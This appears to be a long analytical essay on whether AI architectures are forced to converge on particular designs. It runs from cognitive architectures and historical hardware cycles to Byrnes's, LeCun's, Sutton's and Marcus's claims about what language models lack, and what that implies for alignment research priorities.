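A cognitive architecture is a program that supplies the fixed machinery of a mind, to which its users add knowledge for particular tasks. In *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom described what three of these programs, Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, had in common. Each of them had helped to develop at least one. Researchers now call the result the Common Model of Cognition. It has five parts:

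- perception;
- action;
- working memory, which holds the current situation;
- declarative memory, which stores facts and experiences;
- procedural memory, which stores what to do when working memory contains a certain pattern.

To add 3 and 4, for example, a rule in procedural memory puts a request for the sum in working memory. Declarative memory supplies 7, and another rule then triggers the action system to write it down.

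Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model in 2021 on brain scans of 200 people doing various tasks. They matched each part of the model to a brain region and found that the model's connections predicted brain activity better than six alternatives did. Sibert, Hake and Stocco repeated the comparison in *The Structured Mind at Rest* (2022) with 168 people resting, eyes open. Three of the alternatives send all signals through a single hub, and the other three arrange the regions in a sequence from perception to action. Working memory is the hub in the Common Model, but perception and action are also directly connected.

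The Common Model again predicted the data best, with a Bayes factor (how many times better it predicts the data) above $10^{250}$ against every alternative. This number multiplies the evidence from all 168 people, so it corresponds to an average factor of about 31 per person. When Sibert and colleagues allowed different wirings to suit different people, they found a 96.4% probability that the Common Model suits the most people. Connection strengths at rest had an average correlation of 0.83 with those during tasks, almost the same as the 0.84 between one task and another.

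These results are good evidence for this wiring over the other six. But all seven candidates had the same five parts, so the test couldn't show whether the brain has five parts, or whether a model with eight would do better. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) calls the model "validated by large-scale neuroscience data", which is too strong. Even a perfect account of human brains wouldn't show that other minds need the same wiring.

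The three programs also differ a lot in how they work. Bello and Bringsjord object in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind* that lining up boxes and arrows doesn't amount to "verifiable convergence". Each of ACT-R's buffers holds one item, while Soar's working memory has no fixed limit. ACT-R has to retrieve facts one at a time before its rules can use them, but Soar's rules can match anything in working memory. Soar also creates a subgoal when it can't decide what to do, and ACT-R has no equivalent.

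Bello and Bringsjord want a proof that the programs write a simple fact, such as that any number times 1 is itself, in logically equivalent ways. That wouldn't show that the programs share a design, because they could store equivalent facts and still use them in different steps. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) points to a more basic problem, that researchers haven't agreed how detailed such a model should be. If the model's parts are defined broadly enough, almost any robot with a memory will fit. Official diagrams can also mislead, since many architectures have more features than people typically use, according to *Cross Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*.

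The programs also share a history. Laird and Rosenbloom created Soar with Allen Newell at Carnegie Mellon University, and Rosenbloom later designed Sigma. John Anderson developed ACT-R at the same university, using the kind of rule-based system that Newell had popularised. Agreement among the three programs is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three groups that had never met.

Much of the resemblance between language-model agents and earlier cognitive architectures is deliberate, so it is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, drew on Soar and similar systems to propose giving language models working and long-term memories, a set of actions and a decision loop. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) encourages designers to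 borrow more. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, describe the usual parts of these agents as planning, memory, tools and control flow. They note that both these agents and the Common Model lack a part that monitors the system's own reasoning.

The same diagram can describe very different agents. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) finds that one diagram covers at least three patterns, including one in which a planner divides a job among workers and another in which a manager consults specialists.

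### Display hardware that kept changing direction

In the early 1960s, a computer had to keep redrawing every point on its screen, and the screen went dark whenever the computer did something else. Engineers added hardware that read a list of points from memory and kept drawing them. They then let this hardware jump between lists, reuse one list to draw a letter in different positions, and do the arithmetic for drawing lines. Once they added conditional steps, the hardware was a general-purpose computer, with so much other work that it seemed to need simple display hardware of its own.

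T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland called this cycle the "wheel of reincarnation" in *On the Design of Display Processors* (1968). According to the Jargon File's entry *wheel of reincarnation*, the cycle continues when someone notices that having two unequal processors is inefficient and moves the work back into the main one, and then the process starts again. The entry adds that the same thing has happened with processors for communications and arithmetic.

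The successful fixes in the first half of the cycle all turned display hardware into a general-purpose computer, but the design didn't stay that way. Someone who saw only that half could have wrongly concluded that it would. Each change made sense given what memory and processors cost at the time, and those costs kept changing. A convergence claim based on costs therefore needs to specify the period it covers. In *Origins of the frame buffer device* (2023), a mailing-list discussion, the programmer Rob Pike says that the cycle seems to have been stuck for about a decade. That may mean it is over, or only that costs haven't yet changed in a way that would make restarting it worthwhile.

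### When agreement is evidence

Suppose each team has a 90% chance of choosing a design if the problem forces it, and a 30% chance if it is only one of several good options. Three independent teams would all choose it 73% of the time in the first case and 2.7% of the time in the second, so their agreement is 27 times as likely if the design is forced. If two of the teams copied the third, only one team chose independently, and the agreement is only 3 times as likely if the design is forced.

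Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the design was forced should raise that to 87% if three teams chose it independently, but only to 43% if one team chose it and the other two copied it.

We also have to count the teams that chose a different design. Gat lists five other robot architectures from those years that their designers developed more or less independently. If none of those had three layers, then three of the eight groups chose a three-layer design. If each group had a 30% chance of choosing one, at least three would do so 45% of the time, so the agreement wouldn't be surprising.

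Agreement between teams is more informative when they had different starting points, because they are less likely to have inherited the same design. The robots are a better case than the cognitive architectures here, since Connell started from subsumption and the others didn't. But the robot builders all had slow computers. Tooth, for example, ran on two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. The builders' agreement is therefore better evidence about what works with slow planners than about what robots need in general. Similarly, most AI laboratories now use chips that are good at multiplying matrices, so they have a common reason to prefer designs that use a lot of matrix multiplication.

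Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience, Part 2* (2024), argue that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions, so systems that solve them are more likely to be alike. They call this the contravariance principle. Suppose a design consists of 10 yes-or-no choices, which gives 1,024 possible designs, and each new requirement rules out half of those that remain. After 10 requirements only one design is left, so three teams that meet them all must have the same design.

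The principle is most reliable when the range of possible designs stays the same, but engineers often use larger systems for harder tasks. A larger system with 20 choices has about a million possible designs, and 10 requirements still leave 1,024. A harder task can therefore have more workable designs than an easier one, even though it rules out a larger share of the possibilities.

The agreement may also be limited to what the task tests. Nayebi proves that two agents must make the same distinctions between situations if both perform almost perfectly and keep no unnecessary distinctions. They can still encode those distinctions differently, much as one thermometer uses Celsius and another Fahrenheit. The assumption that they keep nothing unnecessary matters a lot, because real networks often have room for much more than their tasks require.

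### Whether trained networks form the same representations

Huh and colleagues used similar reasoning for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. They added that larger networks are more likely to find the few representations that suit many tasks, and that training favours simple ones. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks represented images more similarly. They also gave pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and checked whether both represented the same items as similar. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1. They said they didn't know whether that counted as strong agreement.

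A 2025 result supports a version of the hypothesis for text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues learned to translate one text model's codes into another's without any examples of text that both had coded. That would be very hard unless the codes had a similar overall structure. But the models had trained on similar kinds of text, so the result is weaker evidence about networks that learn from different experiences.

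In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues studied small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. Some came from a website where people repeatedly picked images they liked and the site produced variations on them. The researchers then used ordinary training to make networks of the same design draw the same pictures. The trained networks reproduced the pictures but represented them differently. Changing a single weight in a network from the website could alter something meaningful, such as how far the skull's mouth was open, while in the trained networks such changes mostly distorted the picture. Networks with the same architecture and outputs can therefore have different representations. This doesn't refute Cao and Yamins's principle, because drawing one picture is an easy task in their sense.

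The 2026 tests described earlier narrow the hypothesis further, to agreement on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Huh and colleagues also acknowledged that shared hardware and research habits could explain some of the similarity.

### Two predictions that failed

A perceptron, an early type of neural network, multiplies each input by a weight and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold, t. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons can't do certain tasks. The smallest example is recognising when exactly one of two inputs is on. Either input alone must produce a yes, so each weight must be above t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be no, so t can't be negative. With both inputs on, the total is more than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes.

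An extra layer solves this problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit turns on only if the first is active and the second isn't. Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could do more, but they doubted that anything useful about how perceptrons learn would carry over. They reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem.

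Other researchers rejected Minsky and Papert's prediction. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in a layered network contributes to the error. Modern language models have many layers and are still trained this way. Minsky and Papert's proofs are correct, but their prediction went beyond what they had proved. They dismissed the fix that eventually worked, though theirs wasn't a complete convergence argument because they didn't name a single target architecture.

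The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a convergence claim in the title of *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian* (2007). Martin Heidegger had argued that people mostly deal with the world through practised skill, not by consulting facts about it. Some AI researchers had drawn on this idea, and Brooks's robots seemed to fit it because they worked without internal models. Dreyfus thought these systems still couldn't tell what was relevant when circumstances changed, whereas a person knows to ignore a phone ringing in a film and answer one in the kitchen. He concluded that a successful fix would need a model of a body much like ours, with human needs, desires and cultural background.

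Language models now handle many questions about what is relevant, although nobody gave them a body or human needs. They learned from text by people who had both, as a defender of Dreyfus can point out, but learning from what people wrote is a different fix from modelling a human body. Dreyfus may still be right about some physical skills, and he was right to doubt that programmers could solve the problem by writing down enough facts and rules.

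### Turning the cases into a base rate

A reader can use past cases to estimate how often convergence claims come true. The table counts a claim as a success if the target became the usual working fix, even if other designs survived and the resemblance was loose.

| Starting design and claimed target | What happened | Sameness reached | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive robots → three layers | Had become the standard design by 1998 | Same broad parts, different connections | Yes |
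| Cognitive architectures → Common Model | Developers of three programs agreed on five parts | Same broad parts, different algorithms | Yes |
| Useful tools → agents | Companies let chatbots act, and tools survived | Similar behaviour | Yes |
| Display hardware → general-purpose computer | It got there, then engineers added new special hardware | Same abilities, temporarily | No |
| Recurrent models → transformers | Leading hybrids kept mostly recurrent layers | One shared feature, searchable memory | No |
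| Networks that reason → symbol systems | Training made networks systematic without built-in symbols | Similar behaviour | No |
| Perceptrons → something other than layered networks | Layered networks worked | None | No |
| Heideggerian AI → AI with a humanlike body | Language models handled relevance in text without one | Some similar behaviour | No |

That is 3 successes in 8. With so few cases, it's safer to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which keeps a short run of luck from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%. The estimate is then

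$$\frac{3+1}{8+2}=0.4$$

The 95% range is about 0.14 to 0.70, if we assume that every success rate was equally plausible beforehand and that the eight cases are independent and typical of convergence claims.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a success. If success requires the same algorithm carried out by the same parts, none of the eight cases qualifies, and the estimate is 0.1, with a range of about 0.003 to 0.34. The robot and Common Model cases are also doubtful as predictions, because people described the shared design after teams had reached it. Without those two, there is 1 success in 6, and the estimate is 0.25.

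Selective memory also biases the count. Suppose people make 20 convergence claims and 5 come true. If textbooks mention 4 of the successes but only 5 of the 15 failures, a reader will find 4 successes in 9 and estimate a rate of 44% instead of 25%. Forgotten predictions are usually hard to find, and people often describe a winning design as if it had been inevitable. Selective memory can also make failures seem too common, since Minsky, Papert and Dreyfus are famous partly because their mistakes make good stories.

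A fairer method would be to choose a set of old publications, such as all the papers from one robotics conference in 1990, and record every convergence claim in them before looking up what happened. The researcher should also decide in advance how similar two designs must be to count as the same. Otherwise, their opinion of whoever made the prediction could easily influence whether they count a loose resemblance, such as three boxes on a diagram, as a success or a coincidence.

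## Judging the claims about what language models must become

Several prominent researchers think language models lack something essential, and each expects a different design to supply it. Nobody can yet say whether these forecasts are right, but readers can compare the designs and check the forecasts' premises against what happened in 2026.

### Four targets

Steve Byrnes expects a system that learns the way the brain does. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) attributes human intelligence to one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex. He describes this algorithm as "different from and more powerful than LLMs" (large language models). In the 2025 edition, he classes his target as a not-yet-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. A system of that type has a world model, an actor that proposes what to do, and a critic that estimates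 how much reward would follow.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its world model predicts a compressed description of what comes next, rather than the next word or pixel, and leaves out details that nobody could predict. The system uses these predictions to look for actions that best meet its objectives. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that would develop these ideas.

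Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants an agent that learns from its own experience for as long as it runs. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) for a neurosymbolic hybrid, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, stored knowledge and rules for reasoning.

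| Critic | What language models supposedly lack | Target | Main source of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | The ability to keep building new concepts on earlier ones | Brain-like reinforcement learning | Prediction errors and reward |
| LeCun | An understanding of the physical world, and planning | World model with a planner | Predicting what it observes |
| Sutton | Goals, and learning from consequences | Agent that never stops learning | Results of its own actions |
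| Marcus | Reliable reasoning with abstract rules | Networks combined with symbols | Training, plus explicit knowledge |

### Whether they can all be right

Byrnes puts LeCun's design in the same broad class as the brain and MuZero, a 2019 program that learned Go, chess and Atari games without being given the rules. Sutton's preferred agent also fits, since it has a policy, a way of estimating future reward and a model of what its actions do. These systems share broad components but not an algorithm. MuZero searches a tree of possible moves, while LeCun's planner can adjust a whole sequence of actions by calculating how each change affects the predicted cost. Nobody knows which method the brain uses, so we can't tell whether either program matches it.

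The critics also disagree about design choices. Sutton relies on reward, while LeCun wants to use as little reinforcement learning as possible and rely mostly on a planner. Marcus wants designers to build in operations on symbols, but Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that methods with built-in human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that can use more computing power.

If the four designs are defined strictly enough that no system fits two of the definitions, at most one critic can be right that every workable fix leads to their design. The probabilities of the four claims then can't add up to more than 100%, so they average at most 25%. Any chance that all four claims are wrong lowers that average.

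With looser definitions, one system can support several of these claims. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned by reinforcement learning, searched for proofs and used Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Sutton and David Silver cited it as an early example of learning from experience, and Marcus cited it as evidence for neurosymbolic AI. A language model had translated AlphaProof's practice problems into Lean, so people who favour language models with added parts could cite it too. We therefore can't use AlphaProof's success to decide which critic is right.

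### Why Byrnes thinks imitation isn't enough

The most detailed of these arguments, which Byrnes published in March 2026, is about continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that a language model normally remembers nothing from one conversation to the next.

Byrnes asks for more than memory, because a person who spends 20 years in a field acquires new ways of thinking, each built on earlier ones. He doubts that any set of notes could give a 15-year-old the same expertise. His examples are programs that start with random weights and become experts by practising, without an expert to copy.

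Suppose developers train a transformer to predict each move a deep Q network makes over a million steps of learning the Atari game Breakout. They then freeze the transformer's weights and have it play the moves it predicts. Byrnes expects it to copy the play in its training data, but not to keep improving for another 10 million moves as the deep Q network would.

An ideal imitator could keep improving because it would consider every possible program, discover that the moves came from a deep Q network, and run the same learning process itself. A real transformer can't search all programs, and with its weights frozen, it would have to reproduce millions of updates to another network's weights using only its temporary activations. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run those steps, and a system that runs them is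 no longer just imitating.

One commenter reported a small counterexample, in which a recurrent network learned to imitate a method for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps and then kept learning successfully up to step 100. That method needs only two numbers per machine, its play count and average payout. By contrast, a deep Q network for Atari has more than half a million weights, each of which affects later updates. The example shows that a frozen network can copy some learning algorithms, so the argument has to depend on scale.

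Byrnes is also sceptical of published claims that transformers can learn a reinforcement learning algorithm from records of it running. A transformer may improve faster than the original algorithm simply because its training data included the algorithm's best strategy. He suggests ending the training data at a point where the algorithm is still improving, then checking whether the transformer goes on to outperform everything in that data. In a discussion of one such paper, a defender cited a graph as evidence that the transformer had done this, but later agreed that he had misread the graph.

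### The model that never saw linear algebra

In his best-known example, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, including everything that depends on it. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context (the text it can read while answering) and asked to solve problems that the books don't cover. He predicts that it will fail, because eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrices, and the model has to work through both each time it produces a token.

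The difficulty comes from the order in which a transformer computes. A layer can use results from earlier layers, including those for earlier tokens, but information can't go back from a late layer to an early one. Suppose working out each new concept in a textbook takes 20 layers, and each concept depends on the one before. A 93-layer model can then work out a chain of four concepts before it runs out of layers. A longer context lets the model read more pages but doesn't lengthen the chain it can work out.

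Written reasoning gets around this limit. Each token the model writes carries the result of its last layer back to the first. With 93 layers and 10,000 written tokens, the model performs up to 930,000 layer steps in sequence. Each token carries little information, at most 15.6 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000, but the model can write many.

Byrnes answers that the notes just give the model more textbook to read. If the model couldn't understand the original explanation of eigenvectors, it won't understand its own explanation either, because its weights haven't changed. Critics reply that a model could learn through reinforcement learning to write notes that suit its early layers. If good notes reduced the layers needed for each concept from 20 to 5, the same model could handle a chain of 18 concepts. The model might also find an analogy that explains eigenvectors in familiar terms, without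 the rest of the chain.

Byrnes accepts that a language model with enough written steps can imitate any computer, so he allows that learning in context is possible in principle. But he thinks it would be hopelessly inefficient and that training wouldn't produce it. His conclusion is therefore a forecast about what engineers can achieve, and an experiment could prove it wrong.

### When stored activity works like weights

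Another reply is that a model's cache of earlier results can substitute for changes to its weights. One commenter suggested that a model could store a rich representation of a new concept at the end of a good explanation and use it later. The model's layers limit this too, because when it processes a new token, its early layers can read only what early layers produced for previous tokens. They can't use an analysis from later layers until the model writes it out as text.

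In recurrent layers, though, there is less of a difference between activity and weights than Byrnes's argument suggests. At full strength, and leaving out the forgetting, Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet correct their state S for a new key k and value v like this:

$$S\leftarrow S-k\,(S^\top k-v)^\top$$

This update is one step of gradient descent, the usual method for training weights, on the squared difference between the value the state returns and the value it should return. In the earlier example, it changed (5, 7) to (3, 7). A model with these layers therefore runs a small learning algorithm on every token, even though people describe its weights as frozen.

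This weakens the claim that a frozen model can't learn by updating something like weights, but it doesn't show that such a model can learn linear algebra. The state is small, usually starts afresh with each new text, and learns to match values with keys, not to build concepts that depend on earlier ones. Byrnes grants that a recurrent model with a billion numbers in its state could in principle imitate changes to a billion weights, but he doubts that anyone could train it to do so or afford to run it.

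### Adding real weight updates

A developer can also change the weights while the system is in use. The simplest way is to continue training on new material, but this can destroy old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network has two weights, both 2, and it multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. For the inputs (1, 1), it outputs 4, which is correct. It is then trained to output 5 for (1, 0). Only the first weight affects that output, so training raises that weight to 5, and the network now outputs 7 for (1, 1). Weights of 5 and −1 would get both right, and training on the old and new tasks together could have found them.

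Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026, is a faster method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. In Doc-to-LoRA, a second network reads a document and produces B and A without separate training for each document.

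Byrnes called this a cool idea but not continual learning in his sense. He has a point about capacity, because with a rank of 8, the added matrix can respond to only 8 independent directions in its 4,096 inputs. That may be enough for the facts in a manual but not for a new science. A commenter asked whether much larger adapters, perhaps as large as the model, would count as continual learning. Nothing in the design rules out adapters of that size, so the small ones of 2026 don't show that the method can learn only a little.

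Other researchers have models write their own training examples, or train models in advance to benefit from updates during use. Deciding what to learn is the hard part. For example, a coding assistant may finish a job after 50 mistakes, and training on the full record could teach it those mistakes too.

Another kind of fix leaves the model's weights unchanged during deployment. Developers can add one model's successful work to the training data for the next, so the product learns across releases. Whether "the language model" learns depends on whether the name refers to one set of weights or to the whole product line.

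### Whether it is still an imitation learner

One critic of Byrnes expected small changes to be enough, such as occasionally training a model on its own reasoning. Byrnes asked what would update the weights. If the updates teach the model to copy a teacher, the model is still imitating. If they reward success or build on the model's own discoveries, the code that makes the updates is a continual learning algorithm, and the ability to keep learning didn't come from imitation.

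This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the narrow claim nearly true by definition. Whenever a language model starts to learn continually, Byrnes can attribute the learning to the added updates and keep his claim about imitation. Builders can then learn little from the claim about what they need to replace. They might keep the transformer, its pretraining and its tools, and add one program that updates the weights.

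Byrnes says that the narrow point doesn't rule out language models reaching superintelligence. His target claim gets more support from his separate belief that no closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and put them into their own weights, even with training on their own output. If he is right, the simple fix would fail, but he has not defended this belief in as much detail, and experiments could test it.

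### What the experiments show so far

Byrnes noted that nobody had done the linear algebra experiment he described. A good version would compare three copies of a model trained without linear algebra. The first would have the textbooks in its context, the second would have them and could also write notes for weeks, and the third would be trained on them. If only the third could solve new problems, that would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view of context. If none could, the model might be too weak, so the test also needs an ordinary model of the same size that learned linear algebra in pretraining.

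The closest existing evidence comes from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a grammar book in its context, translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al.) later found that nearly all of such gains came from the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. That fits Byrnes's view that models are better at using examples than at learning a connected set of ideas from context. But the models tested are old, and they had already learned about grammar in training.

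Lake and Baroni's network shows that a network can still learn some things when its weights are frozen, but the word puzzles it was tested on were shallow and closely resembled the ones it was trained on.

Standard tests don't help much with this question because they measure what a model can do on one occasion. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at Berkeley, argues that they don't measure the ability to learn, and has worked on benchmarks for it. The useful measurement is how much a system improves between its first and hundredth related tasks, compared with a copy that starts afresh each time. A system that scores 90% on both tasks may be very capable, but it shows no measurable learning.

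### The Riemann hypothesis

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes answered the objection that if a much better kind of AI existed, someone would have found it already. He pointed out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, despite a long-standing million-dollar prize. Both that proof and the missing idea in AI might still turn out to be elegant.

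In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution, although a research version of Claude had made progress on a related problem. By October, AI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the full hypothesis with Claude. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean code that passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages.

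The proof fits Byrnes's analogy, since a solution that took 167 years to find is a good example of something that existed before anyone discovered it. But he also expected language models to be helpful research tools, in the same category as earlier software, and not to discover the next kind of AI themselves. That is harder to believe now, because a system that can help find this proof might also help find a better learning algorithm.

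The proof also counts against a well-known argument of LeCun's. If a model makes an uncorrectable mistake on each token with probability e, the chance that n tokens contain no mistakes is

$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of e = 0.01 per step, the chance of getting n = 1,000 steps right is (1 − e)^n, or about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of getting 17 million lines right without corrections, a system could make only about one error per 25 million lines. The formula is correct for a system that can't revise its work, but real systems can find and fix mistakes, especially with Lean to check each step, so errors don't have to accumulate.

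The proof bears less directly on whether language models can build new concepts. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude therefore did not invent everything without outside help. Using the result to test a claim about models with frozen weights would also require knowing whether Claude's weights changed during the project.

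The Lean code records which definitions depend on which, so a researcher could look for new concepts by finding the longest chain of definitions that are new to the archive, each using the one before. A library can be enormous because it covers many separate cases or because its ideas build on one another, and only the second would seriously challenge Byrnes. If the chain is long, and Claude used the definitions at the end of it correctly with frozen weights, his view of context is probably wrong.

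The October proof may be easier to learn from. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked through it, unlike other recent AI proofs, so they can judge whether its ideas are new or a clever combination of known ones.

Smaller problems show that models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen. In a February challenge called First Proof, mathematicians chose 10 research questions unlikely to be in the training data, and the models solved over half within a week, with varying levels of autonomy, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). New questions can still rely on familiar concepts, though, so a model could pass this test and fail the linear algebra one.

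AI was also still uneven at mathematics in the autumn. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight estimated in October that AI made him about 50% more productive. It could do hours of work in minutes on some steps but was bad at others.

### A verdict on each claim

Byrnes makes a good case that long-term expertise requires a large store of knowledge that changes with experience and lets new ideas build on old ones. He hasn't shown that this store must consist of weights. Even if it must, that would establish much less than the architecture he argues for, because a language model could update its weights without having a critic or resembling the cortex. The brain is proof that at least one algorithm can do what he describes, but a convergence claim is true only if every workable algorithm is of that kind.

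For now, "brain-like" can mean at most having the same broad parts, because nobody has written down the algorithm, so its steps can't be compared. The fixes that compete with his target include larger adapters, training a model on its own successful work, and language models with several added systems. *My research agenda and work* describes the last of these, with additions for continuous learning and for managing the system's own thinking, as the most likely route to AI capable of taking control. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* similarly expected "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM".

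If a frozen model succeeded in the linear algebra experiment, that would refute Byrnes's premise about context. He gives a different test for his wider forecast. He expects that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If one does, the forecast is wrong, but the test only works if everyone agrees beforehand whether a model that updates its own weights still counts as a language model. He also guessed in 2025 that this kind of training would plateau before it produced AGI, but *My AGI safety research* gives no date, so another year of progress can't refute that guess.

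Of these claims, LeCun's has the best theoretical support for the feature it says is unavoidable, because a theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that any sufficiently general agent must contain predictive information. But an ordinary transformer could contain that information, and LeCun's design also has a separate predictor that works with compressed descriptions and a planner that uses the predictor. Researchers can therefore agree that an agent needs predictive information without agreeing on its algorithm or parts.

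His list of alternatives would have to include models that predict video or sensor readings token by token, and language models that learn to act through trial and error. Refuting the strict claim would require a robot controlled by one of these models to learn jobs in unfamiliar kitchens as quickly and reliably as people do, without a separate predictor of the kind he describes. Better proofs or essays wouldn't settle the question, because his main objection concerns the physical world.

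The strength of Sutton's argument that a model must learn during use depends on how fast its work changes. If developers retrain a model every four months on everything new, and a job changes once in five years, the model is out of date for at most four months in 60, or about 7% of the time. If the job changes every month, the model is nearly always out of date and needs some way to learn between releases. Notes in its context may be enough when a price list changes, but not when the model has to learn a new profession.

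Many language models already learn from the results of their actions during reinforcement learning, which is part of Sutton's method. But they usually stop learning when training ends, and most of their knowledge comes from people. Doing well on a fixed exam doesn't test his claim that learning must never stop. The claim would be false if a model with fixed weights that could keep notes matched an agent that updated itself every day, for several years, in a job where the important skills kept changing.

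Whether Marcus's claim holds depends most on how broadly "neurosymbolic AI" is defined. Lean is a symbolic system, so the Riemann proof fits a loose definition. In 2025 Marcus argued that language models which use code interpreters had also vindicated the approach. If those systems count, a design needs only access to some exact procedure for the steps that require one. That makes the claim plausible for long proofs and calculations, but a builder could meet the requirement by keeping the language model and attaching ordinary software.

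If he means that reasoning requires a separate symbolic component, the evidence is against that claim. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad while writing their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. The claim becomes impossible to refute if the symbol-like mechanisms that networks develop in training also count as symbolic components. A fair test would ban outside tools, define in advance what counts as a built-in symbolic component, and use problems much longer than any in the training data. If a network without such a component stayed accurate as the problems got longer, the strict claim would fail.

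## Deciding how much alignment research a convergence claim should move

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and much of it may be wasted if language models turn into some other design. A convergence claim may still be a poor reason to change projects, even if it is likely to be true, when most present research would also work on the new design. If almost nobody is studying that design, the claim can be a good reason to change projects even if it is unlikely to be true.

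### Three positions

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in November 2016 that the field's largest focus should be AI that could do what people do, built from existing methods and without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought there was a better than 10% chance that such systems would be built. He also thought work on them could start at once, since researchers could already write code that might produce one with enough computing power. Even if AI needed a new idea, he expected it to use many of the same techniques and share many of the same problems.

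Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing the details of future AI. Suppose it will have one of four architectures, each needing completely different safety work, and the most likely one has a 40% chance. Someone who works on that one has a 40% chance of doing something useful and a 60% chance of wasting their work. Knowing the answer in advance would therefore make their work at most 2.5 times as valuable on average.

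His forecast was right about the broad design, since developers made today's strongest systems largely by scaling up neural networks. But he expected reinforcement learning to produce them, whereas in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) Byrnes attributes nearly all of language models' abilities to imitating human text. If Byrnes is right, the forecast missed how these systems get their abilities, which is the part that matters most for safety.

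Byrnes wants more people to prepare for brain-like AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* he estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He describes his own research as a hedge. Since nobody knows which algorithm will produce AGI, he thinks different researchers should plan for different ones, and far fewer are planning for the brain-like kind. He doesn't want the others to stop working on language models. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, he admitted some surprise at what language models could do, and told people who worry about them, "Great. Go work on LLM safety."

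In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that people who think AI needs a new paradigm shouldn't conclude that its dangers are far away, because the new paradigm could arrive within a few years.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. Christiano's argument supports a large effort on existing methods, Byrnes's supports a larger minority working on something else, and Alexander's is about dates. They leave open how many people should move.

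### From the feature to the danger

It helps to split a convergence claim into separate probabilities, because the forced feature is often much more likely than the whole target. In Byrnes's case, the feature is continual learning and the target is a brain-like agent. If, purely for illustration, the first very powerful AI has an 80% chance of learning continually, and a 25% chance of being brain-like if it does, then the whole target has a 20% chance. The 25% should probably be low if "brain-like" means a shared algorithm, since none of the past cases counted earlier converged on one.

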